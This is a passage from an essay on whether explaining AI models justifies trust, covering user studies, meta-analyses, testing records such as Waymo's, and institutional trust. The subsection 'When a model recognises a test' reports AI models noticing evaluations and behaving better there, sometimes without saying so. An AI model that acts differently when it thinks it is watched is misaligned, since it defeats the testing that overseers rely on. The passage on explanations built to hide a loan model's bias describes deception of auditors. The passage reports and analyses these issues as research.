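Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies that had found a benefit from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy, but letting the AI decide alone would have raised it further.

The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by following it blindly. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had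 most influenced the AI's answer. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying the AI.

| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the most influential words | 88% |

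People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks. But adding explanations did not significantly improve on the results people achieved with the confidence score. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

These two effects can easily cancel. Suppose that the AI is right 84% of the time, and that an explanation raises people's accuracy by a points when the AI is right and lowers it by b points when the AI is wrong. The overall change is

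0.84 × a − 0.16 × b

If a is 2 and b is 10.5, the change is zero. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation did nothing, even though it had made people considerably worse at catching errors.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a sentence or two arguing for whichever answer the AI had picked, so when the AI was wrong, people read a competent argument for a wrong answer. The team also tried showing arguments for the AI's top two answers whenever it was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers it was unsure about, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall, perhaps because it is easier to suspect an answer than to find the right one.

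People still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best version said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on that task obvious and then learned to be wary of it. They made this guess after seeing the results, but it fits the idea that an explanation helps people who already know enough to see that it is wrong.

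### Making people think first

Explanations can't help people who don't read them carefully. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people seldom study each explanation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is good. They tried to interrupt this habit in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, along with how much carbohydrate each one would cut and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested removing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrates.

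Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Decide, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions on which the AI was right (worked out from the other rows) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

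When the advice was on screen from the start, people followed 64% of the wrong suggestions about what to remove. A second group, who had to do something first, followed 48%. This was an improvement, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions. Accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so the second group seems to have lost about as much accuracy by ignoring good advice as it gained by ignoring bad advice.

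The experiment shows that the same explanation can have different effects depending on when it appears. It can't show whether explanations helped or hurt, because all the participants with an AI saw them. People who reported more trust in the AI followed more of its wrong suggestions about what to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones. When the AI's advice was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses designs by asking customers what they prefer may choose ones that leave them worse at handling wrong advice.

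The extra effort may not help everyone equally. On the complete task of choosing both the ingredient and its replacement, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Other people went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the choice of ingredient alone, both groups improved by similar amounts.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined why explanations might both reduce and increase people's reliance on wrong AI advice. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and counted how often someone abandoned a correct first judgment for wrong advice. Explanations directly made this less common, presumably because people could see that something was wrong. But they also made people think the AI was more competent and more responsible for the result, and both beliefs were associated with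 following wrong advice. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but only measured the beliefs, so the indirect effect is less certain than the direct one.

### Doctors and data scientists

Experts might do better, since they can recognize a sensible reason. The US Food and Drug Administration had hoped so, and called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it.

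The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case notes and chest X-rays of patients struggling to breathe, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help they were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from reasonably accurate models and from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

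| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the biased models were conspicuously wrong. The model that relied on age highlighted signs of low bone density, outside the lungs, where no clinician would look for pneumonia. Even so, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, and that gain could be due to chance. The range of uncertainty runs from a further loss of nearly 3 points to a recovery of about 7, so a modest benefit is still possible, but a full remedy is not.

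Clinicians also have to work out what a heatmap means. A bright patch on a collarbone could mean that the model is broken or that it detected something the clinician missed. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

Explanations add little for some specialists even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

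People who build models for a living might be expected to read explanations better than doctors do. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two popular tools, one that displays Shapley values and one that fits additive models of the readable kind Rudin recommends. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes how eleven Microsoft employees used such tools to examine a model trained on incomes from the 1994 US census.

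The charts sometimes helped participants spot missing values in the data. More often, participants misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some couldn't say what the charts showed. Several were ready to use the model even though they felt something was wrong with it. This was still true when the researchers altered the explanations to make no sense. Kaur was surprised that participants invented stories to explain oddities in the data.

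Eleven people from one company are a small sample, but a survey of about 200 other professionals found similar confusion. Many were willing to base decisions about a model on the charts even though they admitted they didn't understand the mathematics. A bank would rely on people like these to check its model before any loan officer saw it.

### A respectable explanation of a bad model

An explanation that isn't faithful to the model can mislead even a careful reader, and someone may design it to do so. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for producing misleading explanations. In a study with experts in the relevant field, they used these explanations to get participants to trust opaque models that didn't deserve it. They point out that an explanation can match a model's outputs very closely and still conceal its biases.

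In a made-up example, a bank's model receives 1,000 loan applications and rejects only the 100 from members of an ethnic minority. Of those 100 applicants, 95 have a credit history shorter than two years, as do 15 of the other 900. The bank publishes this explanation: "The model rejects people whose credit history is shorter than two years."

The explanation gives the wrong decision for the 5 minority applicants with long credit histories and for the 15 other applicants with short ones. It is right about the remaining 980, or 98%. An inspector who checked it against 20 decisions chosen at random would have about a 67% chance of finding no mismatch:

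0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

The trick relies on a correlation, as in Rudin's example, where the explanation made a model that ignores race look biased. Here the explanation hides a bias that the model does have.

The inspector could expose the trick by changing one fact at a time and running the model again. A rejected applicant would still be rejected with a longer credit history, but would be accepted with a different ethnicity. This test requires access to the model, which the bank may refuse. A sensible reader who had only the explanation would trust the model more than an honest account would justify. Premise 4 therefore depends on premise 1, because trust can't follow a model's reliability if the workings people are shown aren't the real ones.

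### The average effect on accuracy

Single experiments could be unlucky in their choice of task, so it helps to combine many of them. They measure performance in different ways, which is why meta-analyses convert each result to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected slightly for small samples:

g = [ 1 − 3 / (4N − 9) ] × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / s

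Here N is the total number of people and s is the standard deviation within the groups, pooled across both. The correction matters only in small studies. It shrinks the result by about 4% with 20 people and by less than half a percent with 200.

In the beer experiment, people with explanations averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and people with only the confidence score averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of 5. There were about 100 people in each group, so

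s = √[ (6² + 5²) / 2 ] ≈ 5.5

g ≈ 0.996 × (88 − 89) / 5.5 ≈ −0.18

A negative g means that the group with explanations did worse, though in this case the difference was small enough to be chance.

Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right and wrong answers. People who received an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. Adding an explanation improved performance only slightly over advice alone (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 people).

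If accuracy follows a bell curve, a g of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with an explanation would be more accurate than a randomly chosen person without one about 52.5% of the time. In an experiment where accuracy varied as much as it did with the beer reviews, an effect of this size would raise accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, from problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting:

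| Risk of bias | g for adding an explanation to AI advice |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no clear difference. Feature attribution had a g of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but gaps this size could easily arise by chance.

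These averages concern overall accuracy, so they can't show whether explanations made people better at catching errors or just more willing to agree with a model that was usually right. The results also varied between studies, and Haag found that much of the variation came from a few unusual studies. Explanations may be valuable for some tasks, but a bank shouldn't assume they will improve its officers' decisions without testing whether they do.

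A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used a stricter test, comparing people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone. The people pricing apartments failed this test, because they improved greatly with the model's help but still did worse than the model. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data from the meta-analysis's 74 studies and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to do better only where people alone were more accurate than the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores reliably changed this.

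### Learning from outcomes

Berger and colleagues accept these results but attribute them to the design of the experiments. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice, and never found out which were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions with outcome feedback, where people are told the correct answer after they decide.

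Explanations and feedback might work better together because people can use feedback to check the patterns that explanations reveal. Suppose a loan officer sees from the explanations that a model often marks applicants down for being self-employed. She can't tell from this alone whether the model is right to do so. If she also learns how the loans turned out, she may find after a few dozen cases that the model is too harsh on the self-employed but reliable for everyone else.

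The reanalysis fits this idea. The table shows the estimated g for people and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone. The brackets give the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, on the analysis's assumptions:

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

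Berger and colleagues found that feedback was associated with an improvement of about 0.6 in studies with explanations, and they estimated a 97% probability that the true difference is positive. They found no evidence that feedback made a difference in studies without explanations.

The −0.31 and Haag's small positive figure are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Haag compared people who had explanations with people who had only the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues compared the human-AI combination with the better of the person and the AI, which is usually a much higher standard. Explanations could improve people's decisions a little and still leave them much worse than those of an AI working alone.

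This is the strongest objection to the pessimistic findings, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so participants in the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Three of the seven tasks that combined feedback with explanations come from Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Similar accuracy makes it easier for the two together to beat either one alone, with or without feedback.

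In the same experiments, all participants got feedback after every item, but only some got explanations. If feedback were enough to make explanations useful, the people with explanations should have done better than the people with confidence scores, but they didn't on any of the three tasks. They may have needed more time. They saw 50 reviews or 20 logic questions in about 15 minutes, whereas a loan officer might use the same model for years.

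A better experiment would assign both explanations and feedback at random, making four groups, and then calculate

benefit of explanations with feedback − benefit of explanations without feedback

Berger and colleagues predict that this will be clearly positive, and they call for experiments that vary feedback in this way. If they are right, the usual demand that a bank explain its model is not enough, because its staff also need feedback.

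Loan officers can't easily learn from outcomes whether a model's explanation led them to the right decision. A loan may take years to go bad, and by then the officer has probably forgotten the explanation. She also never learns whether the applicants she rejected would have repaid. If the model is too harsh on self-employed applicants and she follows it, nearly all the evidence of its mistake would have come from loans the bank didn't make.

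## Trust based on testing, track record and checking

A loan officer sees too few outcomes to judge a model, but her bank can run the model on thousands of old loans and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. If the predictions are accurate, the bank has a reason to trust the model even without an explanation of how it works. This directly challenges premise 5, that nothing else would serve as well as openness. People already trust many machines this way. Shen points out that doctors use electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but come to trust the device over time.

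### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable, using two drugs as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for over half a century, though why it works is still uncertain. Engineers know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge will stand, but medical researchers know far less about causes. The results of testing a treatment are therefore often more dependable than the theories meant to explain them.

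Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. Researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group.

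On this view, a hospital that picks a readable model over a more accurate opaque one may be harming patients for the sake of a preference. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that putting interpretability first is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have to take this into account. This is a good reply if doctors would otherwise not use the black box, since its accuracy would then help nobody, but a weaker one if they only need time to see its results before using it.

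Comparing models with drugs sets a high standard for testing, because a new drug usually has to pass randomised trials on patients, whereas a developer may test a model only on stored data. London wanted trials that compare a model with current care, approval only for the tasks on which the model had passed testing, and repeated checks as medical practice changes.

### Reliable processes as grounds for belief

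A more general version of the argument comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) ask how scientists can justifiably believe the results of computer simulations that take too many steps for anyone to check. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and someone can know whether a machine is reliable without opening it.

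In Goldman's theory, the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no evidence that it is. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have such evidence, and they describe four sources of it:

- **Verification and validation:** the program solves its equations correctly, and its results match measurements.
- **Robustness:** models built in different ways give the same result.
- **Track record:** the techniques have worked before, and people know where they have failed.
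- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge whether the assumptions and results are sensible.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people, and the other modelled whole populations and the travel between them. The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second had 5% to 10% more people falling ill. Such agreement is weaker evidence for learned models, because two networks trained on the same faulty data can easily make the same mistake.

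Each check also has to be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of checks ends. Explanations have the same problem. The bank that hid its bias behind a rule about credit history gave an explanation that itself needed checking.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies the argument to medical AI, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning in general. Durán thinks reliability requires more than high accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Durán still considers it unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted science supports inferring criminality from a face.

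The network probably needed a harder test, on a larger and more varied set of photos, as someone who favours testing could argue. But people had a reason to demand that test because of what they knew about crime, not because of the network's score.

### Shen's argument about access

Shen makes the case against requiring interpretability in the most detail. He builds on the idea that trusting a model means trusting it to keep a particular contract, and he gives the contract three parts: the inputs it covers, the measurements to make on them, and a rule for what counts as success. A hospital's contract for a screening model might cover scans of women aged 50 to 70, measure missed cancers and false alarms, and require the model to miss fewer than 10% of cancers and raise false alarms for fewer than 5% of healthy women. Then

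trustworthiness = P(the model meets the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

This is a subjective probability, so two people with different evidence can give the same model different scores.

Shen calls each piece of evidence a "behavior certificate", which combines an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do. He suggests rating certificates from 1 to 5 for correctness, relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof about a model might get 5 for correctness but only 1 or 2 for the other two, while a test on fresh data might get 4 for all three. Developers of early medical models often tested a model on patients at one hospital and concluded, without enough evidence, that it would work at another.

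He then sets out a ladder of access to a model:

| Level | Access | What a person can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know the model exists | Nothing |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only in limited ways | What kinds of input and output it has |
| 2 | Can run it at will | How it performs on any task and data |
| 3 | Can also see and understand its workings | What it has learned and how it decides |

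Judging whether a model will keep a contract requires evidence about its behaviour. Anyone at level 2 can collect that evidence by running the model, so Shen concludes that level 2 is enough and that interpretability (level 3) isn't necessary.

He also argues that understanding how a model works isn't sufficient for trust. Reading the code may be enough to trust a short program, but engineers test long programs however carefully they have read them. The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned users about possible bugs in some code by writing, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". It is also mathematically impossible for any general procedure to work out from a program's code everything the program will do.

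Shen's argument that level 2 is sufficient is nearly true by definition, because he treats trustworthiness as a prediction about behaviour and level 2 as the power to observe any behaviour. But a hospital can't learn from running a model on scans which patients really had cancer, or what next year's scans will look like. Shen accepts that testing can take "enormous effort". His title calls the ability to run a model "necessary and sufficient", but in the text he says only that it is necessary for many real problems. He allows that inspection alone may be enough for a simple model with a simple contract, such as a four-line rule list.

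The ladder also shows who can use this kind of evidence. The bank is at level 2 or higher, while the applicant is at level 1, or at level 0 if nobody has told her about the model. She can't run the tests herself, so she has to trust whoever did.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails at a rate p, and a hospital tests it on n independent cases of the kind it will meet in use. The chance that it passes every test is

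(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If the failure rate were any higher, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. The true rate may be much lower, but a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year couldn't rule out nearly 100 failures among them. A single failure in the tests would raise the upper limit to about 4.7/n, or one case in 630.

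Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has a long enough record to try this on. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. In three cities they had no crashes at all that caused a serious injury or death, so the 3/n rule applies:

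| | Driverless miles | Highest plausible rate of serious crashes, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there. The Austin record is barely long enough to support the same conclusion for that city. The Atlanta record has no serious crashes, but it is weak evidence by itself because average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without one.

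Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. The Institute counted a broader class of crashes over an earlier period, so its results don't contradict the table.

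### When the inputs change

The 3/n rule works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model misreads 1 in 10,000 ordinary scans but 1 in 50 scans from an old type of machine. If the old machine produced only 1 in 1,000 of the test scans, the model has about a 70% chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. If it passes, the hospital would conclude, correctly for its own scans, that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At another hospital, where half the scans come from the old machine, the error rate would be about 1 in 100.

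Durán thinks something similar happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its abilities. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Its American results gave South Korean and Danish hospitals little reason to follow it, though disagreeing with local doctors doesn't prove that the system was wrong.

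On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from driving on freeways without a human driver, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, three cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and some corrective changes, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

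The ban is compatible with the good safety record. Waymo's figures for human drivers leave out freeways, and a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything doesn't count as an injury crash. Quartz (2026) also mentions that the cars in the dataset drove only on previously mapped urban roads, and a new closure can make a map out of date. In Shen's terms, the evidence is strong for a contract about injuries on city streets but poor for one about obeying freeway closures.

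California's condition for lifting the ban is also about behaviour, since Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. An explanation of the software wouldn't meet that condition, but inspecting the software might help engineers to meet it. A car that fails to detect a closure needs a different repair from one that detects it and drives in anyway, and a repair could fail because engineers confused the two.

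Inspection can also show in advance that a model will fail in a new setting. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and rated those with asthma as having a lower risk than average. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had used the network to decide who could go home, the hospital would have withheld the care that made the predictions accurate. Tests on past patients couldn't have revealed this problem, because the predictions for them were correct. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

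London replied that the network correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested it on. That is true, but someone has to notice that the new decision is different. The odd asthma result is a good clue, and it is much easier to find in a readable model.

Shen accepts that inspection is useful for finding weaknesses. His example is a model that recognised chocolate sauce partly from the presence of a spoon. Anyone who learns this can predict, without testing new pictures, that the model will do badly on pictures of sauce without spoons. Inspection can also reveal that a model is unfair before anyone has settled on an exact definition of fairness to test. It is much worse at showing that a model will succeed, because even a model found to have learned dozens of sensible things may still make a mistake that nobody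 has found.

### Disasters too rare to test for

If a failure would be catastrophic, people may want it to happen less than once in a billion uses. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion tests without a failure, or 95 years of testing at one test per second. Testing every possibility is no easier. A program with 60 yes-or-no branches in a row has about 10¹⁸ paths, and a computer that tried a million paths per second would need over 36,000 years to try them all.

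Updates make the problem worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. If Waymo released a new version every 10 million miles and counted only the current version's miles, even a version with no serious crashes could have a true rate as high as 0.3 per million miles. The rate for human drivers across all the cities is 0.21.

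Ignoring the miles driven by earlier versions would be too strict, since an update usually changes only part of the system. Waymo also reviews each version before release, so its crash record is partly evidence of how well those reviews work. The track record Durán and Formanek describe is similar, because it belongs to a way of building things rather than to a single product. Waymo's record will reassure people only as long as the company keeps reviewing new versions as carefully.

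Some programs would take an impossible number of tests to check fully, but inspecting them can provide a proof instead. MIRI describes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. It can catch rare bugs that tests miss, and engineers have used it on pacemakers, rail control systems and computer chips, where a flaw in one Intel chip cost the company $500 million. But the proof covers only what is in the specification, and Fox warned in 1993 that most systems operate in surroundings that nobody can fully monitor or predict. A specification for safe driving, for example, would have to define a closed road, including kinds of closure that its writers had never seen.

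### When a model recognises a test

Trust based on testing also depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as it does in use. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in a cybersecurity scenario than an older one, but their output more often described it as a test. Their better behaviour might therefore not carry over to real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, passing more tests does not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

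If a model always gives the same output for the same input, as Shen assumes, it can behave differently in tests than in real use only if the tests look different to it. A hospital can easily prevent this by testing a scan reader on real scans. Preventing it is much harder with an AI agent that can explore its surroundings, because a perfectly realistic test of whether the agent would attack someone's computer might need a real victim.

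Inspecting a model's internals during testing can provide evidence that its outputs alone can't. Researchers learned this way that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it. A developer who finds signs of this knows to give the test results less weight, even without understanding much else about the model.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Sometimes people can check every answer a model gives, and then its general reliability matters much less. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a language for writing proofs. A small program checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

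The program can check the proof without any information about who wrote it or how they thought of it. If the model had produced 99 wrong proofs first, the program would have rejected them, and the hundredth would be no less certain. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but that statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Mathematics also avoids the difficulty that Fox described, because a theorem specifies exactly what must be proved, and changes in the world, such as roadworks, don't affect it.

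Relying on an unchecked proof is riskier than relying on a checked one. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer could check.

A checked proof can give certainty to people who don't understand it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao et al.) that the real goal of mathematics is understanding, and that solving problems is only a proxy for it. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems. Their objection applies even to correct proofs. A proof that nobody can follow may settle whether a conjecture is true without giving mathematicians the ideas they hoped to gain by working on it.

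People can know that a result is true before they understand why, and knowing it is true may make them readier to look for an explanation. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for a certain logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

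How well testing and checking can replace openness therefore depends on what people want. A woman having a scan mostly wants the right answer, and the model's good record on patients like her is the best evidence that she will get it. A rejected loan applicant may also want to know what to change before she applies again, which she can't learn from the model's accuracy on 10,000 other people.

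## Trust in the people and institutions behind a model

A rejected loan applicant can't test the bank's model herself, so any confidence she has in its record depends on her trust in the people who ran the tests and published the results. She may also care about who would put right any mistake the model made about her. These reasons for trust have little to do with how the model works, so they are another challenge to premise 5, that nothing else would serve as well as openness.

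### Researchers or a company

Cech and Wagner (2019), in *eRollin' On Green*, studied a digital tool that residents of Aspern Seestadt, a district of Vienna, worked on with a local research laboratory. The tool showed each person's carbon footprint and gave a detailed account of its data sources and calculations, including their limitations. According to the summary in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, people valued this account, but it didn't notably change their experience of the tool or their intention to use it. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, rather than a profit-seeking company, had made it.

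This is a single local project, and the residents helped create the tool, so some of their trust may have come from taking part. A wrong carbon footprint also does its owner very little harm. Someone who had just lost a mortgage might study the calculations much more closely.

An experiment on a different kind of system also suggests that explanations do little to increase trust in the developers. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people filled in a trust questionnaire about a system with and without explanations. The explanations raised overall trust and made the system seem more competent (what Mayer and colleagues call ability), whether they came as pictures, rules or ordinary sentences. They didn't raise ratings of the developers' intentions (benevolence). They also didn't raise ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was, so the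 extra trust doesn't seem to have come from a feeling of understanding.

Many people are wary of AI companies' intentions. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons don't like the big AI companies. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей*, describes a CNBC poll that asked people aged 18 to 34 about nine leading figures in AI. Most respondents didn't trust them to act responsibly.

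A company that people distrust gains less from explaining itself, because they may suspect that it would sound reassuring whatever its model did. Suppose again that an applicant is 60% confident that a bank's model treats women fairly, and that she then reads a reassuring account of it. How far her confidence should rise depends on who wrote the account:

| Who wrote the account | Chance of reassurance if the model is fair | Chance of reassurance if it is unfair | Her confidence afterwards |
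|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that always reassures | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| An honest bank | 90% | 30% | 82% |
| A strict outside auditor | 90% | 10% | 93% |

The text could be the same in all three cases. If she thinks the bank always reassures people, she learns nothing from the text, even if every word is true and she understands it perfectly.

### Seven facts about a decision

Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, compared several possible grounds for trust in one study. They recruited 362 people online and discarded the answers of 42 who had failed checks on their attention, which left 320. Each person read two short scenarios. In one, an AI model contributed to a meal plan, and in the other to a prison sentence. Ashoori and Weisz varied seven facts about the decision, each with two versions, which gave 2⁷ = 128 scenarios. Five people rated each scenario. The table gives average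 ratings of trustworthiness from 1 to 4, and the share of the variation that each fact accounted for once the analysis had allowed for the others:

| Fact | Higher rating | Lower rating | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information on how the model was trained and tested | Available: 2.4 | Not available: 2.0 | 10% |
| Stakes | Meal plan: 2.4 | Prison sentence: 2.0 | 8% |
| Whether examining the model reveals its reasons | Yes: 2.4 | No: 2.1 | 7% |
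| Who trained the model | Data scientists: 2.3 | An automatic process: 2.1 | 2% |
| The model's recommendations for other people | Available: 2.3 | Not available: 2.2 | 1% |
| The model's confidence | Available: 2.3 | Not available: 2.2 | Under 1% |
| Who makes the final decision | A person: 2.3 | The AI: 2.2 | Under 1% |

The last two differences could be due to chance. The results favor openness, since two of the three largest effects come from information about the model. Ashoori and Weisz call readable models the most important factor, but information about training and testing had a slightly larger effect on trustworthiness.

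That result is partly due to the questionnaire. One of the four questions about trustworthiness asked whether the decision maker needed more information about how the model was trained and tested. People who had just read that this information would not be available would almost have to say yes. But the effect was about as large on ratings of technical competence and of how much people liked the process, neither of which included this question.

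A more serious limitation is that participants never saw an explanation, only a sentence saying that anyone who examined the model could understand its decisions. The study therefore measured how much the promise of openness appealed to them. An actual explanation might have confused them or revealed something they disliked. Secrecy also affected what participants thought of the model's makers. One wrote of the missing information, "It makes me think they are hiding something."

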